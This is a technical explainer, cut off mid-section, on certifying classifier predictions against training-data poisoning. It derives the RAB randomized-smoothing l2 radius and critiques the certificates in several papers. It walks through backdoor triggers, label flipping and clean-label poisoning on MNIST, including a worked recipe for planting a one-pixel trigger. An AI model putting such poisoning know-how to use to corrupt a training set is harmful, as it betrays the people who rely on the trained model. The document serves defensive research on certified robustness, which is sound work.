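# Certified robustness of predictions to training-data poisoning within an l2 bound

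## What is certified, and against which attacker

A classifier is a program that gives an input a label, such as "spam" for an email or "7" for an image of a handwritten digit. A machine-learning classifier learns its rules from a training set, a large collection of labeled inputs, so whoever can change the training set can change the classifier. A *poisoning attack* alters training data so that the trained model predicts wrongly. Attackers have many opportunities to do this because developers collect much of their data from the open web or from their own users. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an old attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam full of words from legitimate mail, the filter learns to count those words as signs of spam, and it starts to mark legitimate mail as spam too.

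Many defences against poisoning are empirical: they stop the attacks their designers tried. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) call this a cat-and-mouse game in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. Their example is Neural Cleanse, which looks for a hidden pattern in a model by trying to reconstruct it; other researchers found that it missed patterns of a different size, shape or position. A certified defence is meant to avoid this problem by proving that no alteration of the training data below a stated size, even one nobody has thought of yet, could have changed a given prediction. What the proof covers depends on how the size is measured and on what else the attacker may change. Papers that claim certified robustness to poisoning differ a great deal on both.

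### Attacks on a digit reader

MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, stores each digit as a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. Suppose someone trains a model on it to tell 1s from 7s, and an attacker with access to the training images would like a 1 to come out as a 7. (On a cheque this would be worth something.)

The crude method is a label-flipping attack, which marks a number of 1s as 7s without changing any pixels. A *backdoor attack* trains the model to give a chosen label whenever an input carries a certain pattern, called the *trigger*. For example, the attacker picks six images of 1s, brightens one pixel near the edge of each by a tenth of the range from black to white, and labels the six as 7s. If the attack works, the model learns to associate the bright pixel with 7. It still classifies ordinary digits correctly, so its owner notices nothing until the attacker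 presents a 1 with that pixel brightened. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the central paper on l2 certificates against backdoors, used triggers of one pixel, of four pixels, and of faint fixed noise blended into the whole image.

*Clean-label poisoning* slightly changes training inputs and leaves their labels correct. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular 1 as a 7. The attacker takes a few 7s, keeps their labels, and changes their pixels too little for a person to see, but enough to move the model's internal representation of them towards that of the chosen 1. Training then teaches the model to label nearby representations "7", including that of the chosen 1. The attacker doesn't need to alter the chosen image, so Goldblum and colleagues class this as a training-only attack, whereas a backdoor needs access to both training and test data. A few poisoned images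 can be enough, and Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, give 1% of the training data as a typical amount. The categories overlap because some backdoors use only correctly labelled training images, and Hong and colleagues tested their defence on two such attacks.

### A certificate for one prediction

F(T, x) is the label that a model trained on the set T gives to the test input x. A *certificate* is a proof that this label stays the same, F(T′, x) = F(T, x), for every training set T′ within a stated distance R of T. The *certified radius* of a prediction is the largest R that its certificate covers.

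The defender can compute the certificate from a training set that may already be poisoned, without a clean copy to compare it with. Distance is symmetric, so if the attacker moved the clean set by less than R, the clean set lies within R of the poisoned one and is among the sets T′ that the certificate covers. The defender can then conclude that the clean data would have led to the same prediction, without finding the poison or knowing whether there is any.

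The certificate does not establish that the prediction is correct. A model that would have read a badly written 1 as a 7 even without poisoning can have a large certified radius for that mistake. Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". Rosenfeld thinks this promise is more useful for a loan or parole decision, where the worry is that somebody tampered with the data to force a particular outcome.

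These certificates are pointwise, meaning that each one covers the prediction for a single test input. Earlier work, such as that of Steinhardt and colleagues in 2017, instead bounded the average accuracy of a model trained on poisoned data, assuming that test data and clean training data come from the same distribution. An attacker who wants to change only one prediction can succeed despite such a bound, because one wrong answer hardly changes the average. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore assume an adversary who knows the learning algorithm perfectly and may alter the training set differently for each test input. They describe their defence as the first pointwise one against any type of poisoning.

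Researchers grade a whole model by its *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model predicts correctly and whose certified radius is above a given size. This measure can include correctness because a benchmark's true labels are known. It never rises as the size grows. On the task of telling MNIST 1s from 7s, Rosenfeld reported in 2020 that an undefended network did worse than random guessing once an attacker had flipped 4% of the training labels, while the defended classifier kept a certified accuracy of 75%. Certified accuracy is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can choose a different poisoning for each test input, whereas a real attacker has to choose one training set for all of them.

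An input without a certificate may still be safe. The methods here are conservative and sometimes fail to certify a prediction even when no poisoning within the l2 bound could change it.

### From noisy inputs to noisy training sets

Most l2 certificates for poisoning come from randomized smoothing, a technique first used against small malicious changes to test inputs, not training data. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start from any classifier, run it on many copies of an image x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and return the most common label. If an attacker shifts x slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same amount and still mostly overlaps the original, so a label that won by a wide margin must still win. The radius within which this is guaranteed grows with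 the noise level and the margin. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of this type with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues had strengthened it. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius provable from the vote probabilities alone. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

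The proof makes no assumption about the function that receives the noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw that this function can be the entire procedure of training a model and then using it to classify x, with the training set as part of the input. Wang and colleagues and Weber and colleagues used the same approach in the same year. The defender adds noise to the training set, trains a *base model* on the noisy copy, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and counts the base models' predictions for x as votes. The result is a *smoothed classifier*, which returns the label most often predicted when random noise is added to its training data, its input or both.

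The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and any single base model may be as easy to poison as before. Each vote now requires a training run instead of one pass of an image through a network. Since nobody can train infinitely many models, the defender estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Weber and colleagues set the error rate at 0.001.

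### How large is an alteration?

To use Gaussian noise in this way one has to treat the training set as a point in space. Let it hold n examples of d numbers each, and write all of them out in one row, image after image. That gives a single vector of n times d numbers, which for the 60,000 images of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, is about 47 million. If the attacker changes image i by δᵢ, the *total l2 norm* of the attack is

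√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²),

the square root of the summed squared changes over all training examples. It is ordinary Euclidean length, in a space of 47 million dimensions.

Cohen and colleagues point out that, when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of l2 norm 1 can change one pixel of a single test image by the full 255 grey levels, ten pixels by 80 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. In the poisoning setting, the same bound covers the whole training set. An attacker who spreads a total norm of 1 evenly over all 60,000 MNIST images can change each by about 0.004, which is roughly one pixel by one grey level.

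A defender can put a limit on the attacker in three ways.

1. **A total l2 norm.** The squared changes over the whole training set may add up to at most R². The attacker may spend this on one image or spread it over all of them. Gaussian noise on the training set certifies this budget directly.
2. **A per-example l2 norm on at most r examples.** No image may move by more than e, and no more than r images may move. This is the natural description of a faint trigger stamped on a known number of images.
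3. **Any change to at most r examples.** The attacker may replace an image with static, give it any label, delete it or insert a new one, as long as the count stays within r. Certificates of this kind come mostly from voting schemes such as *bagging*, which trains base models on random subsamples of the training set, and *partition aggregation*, which trains one on each of several disjoint parts.

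The first two can be converted into each other. If r examples each move by e, the sum of squares is r times e², so the total is e√r. The trigger on the six 1s above has norm 0.1, because it changes one pixel by 0.1, so the total for all six is 0.1 × √6, or about 0.24. Weber and colleagues also used triggers of this norm. They fine-tuned their MNIST models on 0.1% of the training data, or 60 images, so six poisoned images would be a tenth of that set. A trigger of the same norm on 2,500 images, 5% of the 50,000 in the photograph collection CIFAR-10, gives a total of 0.1 × √2,500, or 5.

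A certified total radius R covers any trigger with a norm below R/√r when it is added to r images. For example, a radius of 0.25 covers a trigger of norm 0.1 on at most six images. On 2,500 images, it covers only triggers with a norm below 0.005, which is about the size of a one-grey-level change to one pixel in each image.

This arithmetic shows much of the difficulty of l2 certification. The certified radius is the noise level multiplied by a fairly small factor, and the noise level cannot grow much because the base models have to learn from the noisy images. Adding training images does not raise that limit, but the attacker's total perturbation grows with the square root of the number of images poisoned. Levine and Feizi (2020) made this criticism of an early version of RAB in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They pointed out that the norm covers every pixel in the training set, and that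 the largest certificate reported for a set of 13,007 MNIST images was 2 pixels. The criticism is fair, but much less damaging when the training set is small or the attacker controls only a handful of images, as in RAB's fine-tuning experiments.

Hong and colleagues define the distance between two datasets as the sum of the changes to all the images. Weber and colleagues also speak loosely of a sum of magnitudes, but their formula is the square root of a sum of squares, which is the total l2 norm. Six triggers of norm 0.1 have a plain sum of 0.6 but a total l2 norm of 0.24. The Gaussian argument certifies against attacks bounded in total l2 norm. This is the stronger guarantee, because the plain sum is never smaller than the total l2 norm, so a certificate for all attacks with a total l2 norm below R also covers all attacks whose plain sum is below R.

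There is no useful way to convert between the l2 budgets and the budget on the number of examples. Turning an all-black MNIST image all white moves 784 pixels by 1 each, a norm of 28, so an l2 certificate would need a radius of 28 to cover every possible replacement of a single image, even with its label fixed. A certificate for any change to ten images, however, does not cover an attacker who alters eleven images by one grey level each. Insertions and deletions change the size of the training set, and the l2 distance between vectors of different lengths is undefined. Levine and Feizi avoid this problem by counting the insertions and deletions that turn one training set into the other. An altered image then counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, and comparisons with other papers' numbers have to allow for that.

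### Labels, test inputs and the number of poisoned examples

Besides the budget, a certificate embodies a few decisions that are easy to overlook.

Certificates differ in whether they let the attacker change labels. Gaussian noise on pixels does not protect labels, so an l2 certificate assumes they are fixed. A certificate that limits the number of altered examples covers label changes too. Rosenfeld and colleagues treat the reverse case, in which the images are fixed and the attacker may flip a certain number of labels. They suggest that this also defends against clean-label poisoning, because making an image stop matching its label is equivalent to making the label stop matching the image. The intuition is reasonable, but the theorem covers only label changes with the inputs held constant, so it does not apply to a training set with subtly altered images.

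Certificates also differ in whether they allow the test input to change. They don't need to for clean-label poisoning, because the attacker never alters that input. In a backdoor attack, however, the attacker adds a trigger at test time, and a certificate that covers only changes to the training set treats the triggered image as given. Wang and Feizi (2023) write in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that voting schemes protect against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger would fail against a model trained without any poison. Every certificate with a fixed test input needs the same assumption to protect against backdoors, whichever budget it uses.

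The alternative is a *joint certificate*, which covers changes to both the training set and the test input. Wang and colleagues computed one in 2020 by adding noise to training pixels, training labels and test pixels, and measuring an attack by how many of these entries it changed. With 100 training digits and black-and-white pixels, they certified 36% of test images against two changed entries, and they concluded that the existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) goes much further, with separate limits R for the training set and ρ for the test input. For the training set, it covers both the addition or deletion of a limited number of examples and changes to a limited number of examples, with the change to each bounded in l2 norm.

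The last decision is whether to treat r, the number of poisoned examples, as known. A total l2 certificate does not require r. Weber and colleagues nevertheless take r as an input to their certification procedure and report a radius for the individual trigger, which is the total radius divided by √r. Knowing more about the attacker does let the certificate cover a larger trigger, which they present as a benefit, but the total radius stays the same. If the defender assumes six poisoned images and there are really 24, the certificate covers a trigger only half as large as reported. The total radius is valid in both cases, so it is safer to report when r is unknown, as it usually is in practice.

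### What the RAB guarantee compares

Weber and colleagues state their goal as an equation between two predictions for the same test input, which carries the trigger in both cases. On the left, the model has trained on r images with patterns added and labels chosen by the attacker, plus the remaining untouched examples. On the right, it has trained on the same set without the patterns. In the paper's notation, a poisoned example is (xᵢ + δᵢ, ỹᵢ), where ỹᵢ is the attacker's label. Removing the backdoor means setting δᵢ to zero, which does not restore the true label.

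If the total l2 norm of the patterns in the training images is below R, the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to give the triggered test input the same label as it would if the training images lacked the patterns but kept the attacker's labels.

Elsewhere the paper describes certified predictions more loosely, as the ones a model would make after training on the clean training set. In the digit reader example, the attacker's training set contains six 1s with a bright pixel, marked as 7s. The other set in the theorem's equation contains the same six 1s without the bright pixel, but still marked as 7s. A clean set would have them marked as 1s, and no such set appears in the theorem.

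An attacker can therefore succeed in two ways that leave the certificate true. First, the wrong labels alone may cause the error. If a tenth of the training set consists of mislabelled 1s, a model may well start reading some 1s as 7s, with or without a bright pixel. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that a system with their defence can still be vulnerable to label flipping. Second, the trigger alone may cause the error, if it is a malicious change to the test image that would fool even a model trained on unpoisoned data. The certificate does not rule this out because it compares predictions on the triggered image only with each other, not with the prediction on the original image.

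There is a case for limiting the guarantee this way, because it isolates what distinguishes a backdoor from the other attacks, the association between a pattern in the training data and the same pattern at test time. If the equation holds, the attacker gained nothing by planting the pattern in the training images. Other researchers have certificates for label flips and for changes to test inputs, but the three proofs together don't show that a combined attack fails, because each holds fixed what the others allow to change. Weber and colleagues expected that a single framework for backdoors and label flipping would require nontrivial extensions of both methods.

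Certified accuracy partly addresses this problem on a benchmark, because a prediction counts towards it only if it is correct. If the smoothed classifier classifies a triggered 1 as a 1, then the wrong labels and the trigger have evidently both failed on that image. In deployment there is no true label to check against, so only the guarantee itself is available. Even on the benchmark, the check covers only the one triggered image that was tested. The certificate covers all sufficiently small patterns in the training data, but not all the triggers that an attacker might put on the test image.

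None of these gaps exists for clean-label poisoning without a trigger. In that attack, the labels are correct in both training sets and the test input is unchanged, so the training set without the patterns is the clean set, and the same theorem gives the full guarantee one would want. The l2 certificate therefore fits this attacker better than the one Weber and colleagues designed it for.

The table lists the methods whose certificates cover each attacker. Privacy-based methods draw on differential privacy, which limits how much a computation's output can depend on any one record. Deterministic methods track the possible effects of an alteration through each step of training, without voting.

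| What the attacker does | What the defender bounds | Type of method |
|---|---|---|
| Flips labels and leaves inputs alone | Number of flipped labels | Smoothing with random label flips; partition aggregation |
| Slightly changes training inputs, with labels correct and the test input untouched | Total l2 norm | Gaussian noise on the training set, with or without denoising |
| Slightly changes at most r training inputs, with labels and the test input untouched | Per-example l2 norm and r | Gaussian noise, with the total radius divided by √r; privacy-based methods; deterministic methods |
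| Inserts, deletes or rewrites a few examples, labels included | Number of examples | Bagging; partition aggregation; privacy-based methods |
| Plants a faint trigger in training images and uses it at test time, where neither the wrong labels nor the trigger would succeed alone | Total l2 norm of the training patterns | Gaussian noise on the training set, as in RAB |
| Poisons the training set and also chooses a small change to the test input | One limit for each, or one for both together | Joint certificates |

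## Deriving the certified radius from Gaussian noise

Let x be one test image, such as the 1 that the attacker wants to pass off as a 7, and let D be the defender's training set with all its pixel values written in one row. As before, we treat training and prediction as a single function h, where h(D) is the label that a model trained on D gives x. The test image and the training labels stay fixed, so only D varies. Training is usually random, since it starts from random weights and shuffles the images. The theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved for noisy test images still applies, because it holds for random functions as well as deterministic ones.

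The defender adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in the training set D, which makes the label for x random. Before an attack, the smoothed classifier returns the most likely label, A, which has probability pA. The runner-up, B, has probability pB. Both probabilities are exact here, not estimated from a sample of votes. An attack changes the training set from D to D + Δ, where Δ lists the change to every number and ‖Δ‖ is its l2 norm. The task is to find how large ‖Δ‖ has to be before B could overtake A.

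Weber and colleagues argue in the reverse direction, taking pA and pB from the poisoned training set and asking what prediction the clean set would have produced. Because l2 distance is symmetric, the certified radius is the same.

### Telling two noisy training sets apart

Suppose somebody receives a single noisy training set and has to guess whether it started out as D or as D + Δ. A false alarm (type I error) is a guess of D + Δ when the truth is D, and a miss (type II error) is a guess of D when the truth is D + Δ. Always guessing D avoids false alarms but misses every attack, so the relevant quantity is β(a), the lowest miss rate that any guesser can achieve with a false-alarm rate of a. If the noise is large compared with the attack, the two kinds of noisy set look much alike, and β(a) is high.

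This applies to votes because h can be used to guess whether a noisy set came from D or D + Δ. The rule is to train a model on the noisy set and guess D if the model labels x as A, and D + Δ otherwise. This rule raises a false alarm with probability 1 − pA. It misses the attack whenever a model trained on a noisy copy of D + Δ still predicts A, so its miss rate equals A's share of the votes after the attack. No rule with that false-alarm rate can have a miss rate below β(1 − pA), so A's share cannot fall below that value for any h.

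A similar rule gives a ceiling for B. Guess D + Δ only when the model labels x as B. The false-alarm rate is now pB, and the rule detects the attack with a probability equal to B's share of the votes after it, which can be at most 1 − β(pB). A stays ahead if its floor is above B's ceiling, or in other words if

β(1 − pA) + β(pB) > 1.

Weber and colleagues prove this for any noise distribution and for changes to the training set, the test input or both.

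We still need to find β. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that the best guesser chooses D + Δ whenever the likelihood ratio of the noisy set z is above some threshold. This ratio is the likelihood of z if it came from D + Δ, divided by its likelihood if it came from D. The threshold is set to produce the permitted false-alarm rate.

Each z that the guesser assigns to D + Δ adds to both the probability of a false alarm and the probability of detection. The likelihood ratio is the detection probability gained per unit of false-alarm probability, so the guesser should assign the z with the highest ratios first and stop when the false-alarm probability reaches its fixed limit.

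### Down to one dimension

With Gaussian noise, the probability density of z depends only on its distance from the starting point, and the likelihood ratio works out as

exp( (2Δ·(z − D) − ‖Δ‖²) / 2σ² ).

Here Δ·(z − D) is a dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries of Δ and z − D. Everything else in the expression is fixed, so the ratio depends on z only through this dot product. Dividing the dot product by ‖Δ‖ gives s, the distance between z and D measured along the direction of the attack. The best guesser uses only s and chooses D + Δ if s is above a threshold.

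If the attacker brightens one edge pixel in each of six images, the guesser adds up how far those six pixels are from their values in D and divides by √6. The other pixels don't help the guesser, because their noise has the same distribution with or without the attack.

If the noisy set came from D, then s follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If it came from D + Δ, the standard deviation is the same but the mean is ‖Δ‖. This reduces a problem in thousands or millions of dimensions to comparing two normal distributions on a line.

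Write Φ(t) for the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse, which turns a probability back into a position on the line. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. A threshold at σΦ⁻¹(pA) gives the required false-alarm rate of 1 − pA. After the attack, s is below this threshold with probability

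Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖Δ‖/σ ),

which is the lowest share that A can have. The same calculation for B gives a highest possible share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖Δ‖/σ ).

Φ always increases, so A's floor is above B's ceiling exactly when Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖Δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖Δ‖/σ. Rearranging gives the RAB bound. The smoothed classifier returns the same label for every alteration of the training images with

‖Δ‖ < (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

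The bound stays valid if one puts in a lower limit for pA and an upper limit for pB. For a single pattern δ added to r images, dividing by √r gives

‖δ‖ < (σ / 2√r) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Cohen and colleagues mention another way to derive the same formula, which other researchers published soon after them. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each vote share gives a score that changes by at most 1/σ when the data moves by a distance of 1. An attack can lower A's score and raise B's at the same time, so the gap between them can shrink by up to 2/σ per unit of distance, which is why the formula has a factor of one half.

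### The formula in numbers

Suppose 90% of the models label the test image as a 1 and the other 10% as a 7. Then pA is 0.9, pB is 0.1, and the radius is (σ/2)(1.28 + 1.28), or 1.28σ. Weber and colleagues used σ = 0.5 on MNIST, which makes the radius 0.64. The trigger of norm 0.1 on six images has a total norm of about 0.24, so the certificate covers it. In the worst case, this attack reduces the share of votes for "1" from 90% to 79%. An attack of norm 0.64 could split the votes evenly between the two labels.

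The table repeats the calculation for other vote shares, with two labels and σ = 0.5.

| pA (with pB = 1 − pA) | Radius as a multiple of σ | Total radius | Most images that can carry a trigger of norm 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 | 135 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 | 238 |

The radius goes to infinity as pA approaches 1, but very slowly. Raising pA from 90% of the votes to 99.9% multiplies the radius by only 2.4, although the number of images rises nearly sixfold because it depends on the square of the radius.

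With more than two labels, pB can be well below 1 − pA. Many implementations still use 1 − pA for pB to avoid a second estimate, which simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(pA). *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gives both versions. If A has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.77σ and the short one gives 0.25σ. The short formula also can't certify any radius when A has less than half of the votes, while the full formula still gives 0.36σ if A has 45% and the runner-up has 20%.

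### What happened to the dimension

The number of pixels and the number of training images do not appear in the bound, although the total norm of the noise grows with both. Only the noise along the direction of the attack enters the calculation, and its standard deviation is σ however many pixels there are. Weber and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned on 60 MNIST images, which contain 47,040 pixels. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on all of them has a total norm of about 108, some 170 times the radius of 0.64, but nearly all of it is at right angles to the attack and does nothing to hide it.

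The base models, however, have to learn from images with noise in every direction. On one MNIST image the noise has a norm of about 14, half the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. Dimension matters again here because it affects how much noise the images can take before the models stop learning anything useful from them. If they stop, their votes spread across the classes, pA falls towards pB, and the bracket that σ multiplies gets close to zero, so the certified radius is small even when σ is large.

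In 2019, Cohen and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls as more noise is added to test images. On CIFAR-10, their smoothed classifier was right 83% of the time with σ = 0.12, 77% with 0.25, 66% with 0.5 and 47% with 1. At radius 0.5, they could certify no images with σ = 0.12 but 43% with σ = 0.5. Researchers have since improved certified robustness by denoising images before classifying them. When Weber and colleagues added noise to training images, more noise likewise lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones. They chose σ = 0.2 for CIFAR-10, so a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of only 0.26.

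Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling the height and width of an image permits twice the noise. A classifier can average each block of four pixels into one, which halves the standard deviation of the noise, and then classify the result as it would the smaller image. The certified radius therefore doubles. But a visible mark of the same shape and brightness now covers four times as many pixels, so its l2 norm also doubles, and the larger radius gives no more protection against it.

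### Uniform noise, and attacks it cannot hide

The steps before the likelihood ratio do not require the noise to be Gaussian. Weber and colleagues also work out the argument for uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value in an interval of width w. The noisy copies of D then fill a box with sides of length w, and the noisy copies of D + Δ fill an identical box shifted by Δ. A noisy set in the overlap is equally likely to have come from either, so the guesser learns nothing from it. If the set lies outside the overlap, the guesser can tell which one it came from.

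Let V be the fraction of each box that lies in the overlap. If the attack changes the j-th number in the training set by δⱼ, then

V = (1 − |δ₁|/w) × (1 − |δ₂|/w) × …,

with one factor for every number, and a factor of zero wherever |δⱼ| is greater than w. In the worst case, the models voted for A on the whole part of the box that the attack removes, and vote for B on the whole part that it adds. A then loses 1 − V of the votes while B gains as much. A stays ahead if

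V > 1 − (pA − pB)/2.

With class probabilities of 90% and 10%, the overlap has to be more than 0.6. Setting w = 1.73 gives the uniform noise the same standard deviation as the Gaussian noise, 0.5, so that the two bounds can be compared. A one-pixel trigger of norm 0.1 then leaves enough overlap if the attacker puts it on eight images, but not on nine, whereas the Gaussian certificate covers 41. If the attacker spreads the trigger evenly over all 784 pixels, keeping its norm at 0.1, a single poisoned image reduces the overlap to about 0.2, and there is no certificate. This is because, for small changes, the overlap depends almost entirely on the sum of the absolute changes, which is 28 times as large for the spread-out trigger as for the single pixel. The Gaussian bound is the same for both triggers because they have the same norm. Weber and colleagues used Gaussian noise in their experiments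 because it gave the better radius.

Uniform noise also has a hard limit. If the attack moves even one pixel in one training image by more than w, the boxes no longer overlap. A guesser can then identify the source of every noisy set with certainty, so the lowest miss rate is zero at any false-alarm rate. The condition for a certificate becomes 0 + 0 > 1, which no vote share can satisfy. The votes on noisy copies of D contain no information about what h does in the other box, because no noisy copy of D lands there. The certificate fails well before this point, since it requires an overlap of more than one half even when the vote is unanimous. A Gaussian distribution has some density everywhere, so the distributions of noisy copies of D and D + Δ always overlap.

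### Discrete noise: the first attempt

Wang and colleagues had already applied this reasoning to backdoors in February 2020 to compute their joint certificate. Gaussian noise makes little sense for a label, so they used discrete noise. They left each pixel and label unchanged with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaced it with a different value.

Wang and colleagues trained 10,000 two-layer neural networks on noisy copies of 100 MNIST digits, all 1s and 7s, and tried them on 1,000 test digits. The training images, their labels and the test image together have 79,284 entries, and the noise flipped about 7,900 of them each time. With 99.9% confidence, 36% of the test digits were certified against two changed entries. This result was weak enough that they called for new methods.

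The Neyman-Pearson argument explains why the numbers were so low. If the attacker flips one black-and-white entry, noisy sets in which that entry has its original value make up 90% of the total before the attack and 10% after it. In the worst case, the networks trained on these sets all vote for A, and A's remaining votes count nine times as much after the attack as before. For A to keep more than half of the votes, 0.1 + 9(pA − 0.9) must exceed 0.5, so pA must be above 94.4%. Two changed entries require 99.4%, and three require 99.93%, which is slightly more than even a unanimous vote of 10,000 networks can establish with 99.9% confidence. Noise that leaves 90% of entries unchanged does little to hide an alteration, but stronger noise would have destroyed more of a training set that had only 100 digits.

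This work includes at least an evaluation, although Weber and colleagues later dismissed it as a report without any evaluation or analysis. RAB's certificates look much better, partly because they don't cover changes to the labels or the test image.

### How tight is the bound?

Weber and colleagues prove that their general condition is tight. Suppose the defender knows only that A has a vote share of at least pA and every other label has at most pB. If an attack violates the condition, some base classifier with exactly these vote shares has a smoothed version that does not keep the label A under that attack. The theorem assumes that pA and pB sum to at most 1, and that the other labels can absorb the remaining votes without any of them overtaking B. For Gaussian noise, the attacks that satisfy the condition are exactly those with a total norm below the RAB radius. This radius is therefore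 *black-box tight*, meaning that nobody can prove a larger one from pA and pB alone.

The proof constructs the classifier in question by using the best guesser from the derivation as a training procedure. In the digit example, it would add up the brightness of one edge pixel across the six images the attacker will alter, label the test image a 7 if the sum is above a threshold and a 1 if it is not, and ignore the rest of the training set. Nobody trains models this way, but the certificate has to allow for such a classifier because the vote shares alone cannot rule it out.

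The actual smoothed classifier may therefore be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example with a single number as input and noise of standard deviation 1. Suppose the base classifier returns "no" between −0.66 and 0.66 and "yes" everywhere else. At 0, noisy inputs produce "yes" about 51% of the time, so the certified radius is only 0.025. But moving the input away from 0 in either direction raises the share of "yes", so no change to the input can alter the prediction. For a classifier that separates two labels with a straight boundary, however, they show that the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary, and some attack just beyond that distance always succeeds.

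A neural network presumably falls somewhere in between, and published attacks often fail well beyond the certified radius. But a defender who wants a guarantee still has to rely on the formula. *Position* (2025) describes this kind of worst-case analysis as the best-performing way to certify a smoothed classifier, ahead of methods based on differential privacy and Rényi divergence. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses the closed form that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019.

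Improving on the bound requires some knowledge of the base classifier besides its votes. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) used its Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its output can change as its input moves. For noise on test images, this gave larger radii, mostly where the winning label had a modest share of the votes, and it explained part of the gap between certificates and measured robustness. However, it is difficult to prove a limit small enough to be useful. For a standard 110-layer network trained without noise, they estimated a local value of 235, but an estimate cannot support a certificate. The upper limit they could guarantee, by multiplying the layers' constants, was 23 billion. In the poisoning setting, the function is an entire training run followed by a prediction, and a useful limit on how fast its output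 can change is probably even harder to prove.

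## Training the ensemble and computing a certificate

The radius formula takes two probabilities, pA and pB, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network, so RAB estimates them from the votes of N models. Weber and colleagues give two algorithms for this, and the defender runs the first once and the second for every test input.

### The two algorithms

The first algorithm needs the training set (which may already contain poison), the noise level σ and the number of models N. It repeats four steps N times:

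1. Draw fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ for every pixel of every training image.
2. Add the noise to the images and leave the labels as they are.
3. Train a model on the noisy images.
4. Compute a hash of the finished model file, which is a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes. Use it to seed a random number generator, draw one more noise vector the size of a single image, and store this vector with the model.

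The second algorithm takes the test image, the N models with their stored vectors, and guesses for the trigger's norm and the number r of training images that carry the trigger.

1. Add each model's stored noise vector to the test image and let that model classify the result.
2. Count the votes. Call the most common label A and the runner-up B.
3. From the counts, compute a lower confidence bound for pA and an upper one for pB, with error rate α.
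4. Abstain if the bound for pA is not above the bound for pB.
5. Put the two bounds into the radius formula, divided by √r.
6. Return A and the radius if the radius is at least the guessed norm of the trigger. Otherwise abstain.

Step 6 can discard a valid certificate because its radius is smaller than the defender's guess at the trigger size. A defender without such a guess can skip the division by √r and the final comparison, and return A with its total radius.

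Weber and colleagues used 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Every model starts from pretrained weights, so the certificate covers only the images used for fine-tuning, which make up 0.1% of the training set for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% for ImageNette. The noise does not protect against poisoning of the pretraining data. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) state explicitly that their own experiment with a pretrained network assumes the pretraining data is not poisoned.

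### Noise for the test image

RAB adds the stored noise vectors to the test image because its models were trained on noisy images and would otherwise have to classify a clean one. Cohen and colleagues had the reverse problem of classifying noisy images with a network trained on clean ones. In high dimension, noisy and natural images hardly overlap, so such a network can't be expected to classify noisy images correctly. They solved this by adding noise to the training images.

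The certificate requires each vote to depend on the training set only through its noisy copy. Using the hash meets this requirement because the noisy training set determines the model (apart from any randomness in training, which the theorem allows), the model file determines the hash, the hash determines the noise vector, and the model and vector together determine the label. An attacker who alters the training set also alters the hashes, but the certificate still holds because the proof covers any procedure that turns a noisy training set into a label. Weber and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function.

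They also write that independent noise vectors would lead to a less powerful bound. The reason is unclear, since the proof of the RAB radius allows random noise on the test image and ends with the same formula. The hash certainly ensures that the same ensemble always gives the same image the same votes, and that a defender who dislikes those votes can't just redraw the noise.

Some kind of test noise is essential, though. Using σ = 0.2 and a blended trigger on ImageNette, Weber and colleagues found that certified accuracy at small radii was around 20% without test noise and around 80% with it. The 80% can't refer to the images in their main benchmark, which include only successful attacks, because the smoothed classifier got just 30% of those right against this trigger. The comparison doesn't explain the low numbers of Wang and colleagues, who did add noise to the test image. Weber and colleagues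 nevertheless present it as evidence that applying randomized smoothing directly doesn't work well, a criticism aimed at Wang and colleagues.

### From votes to a confidence bound

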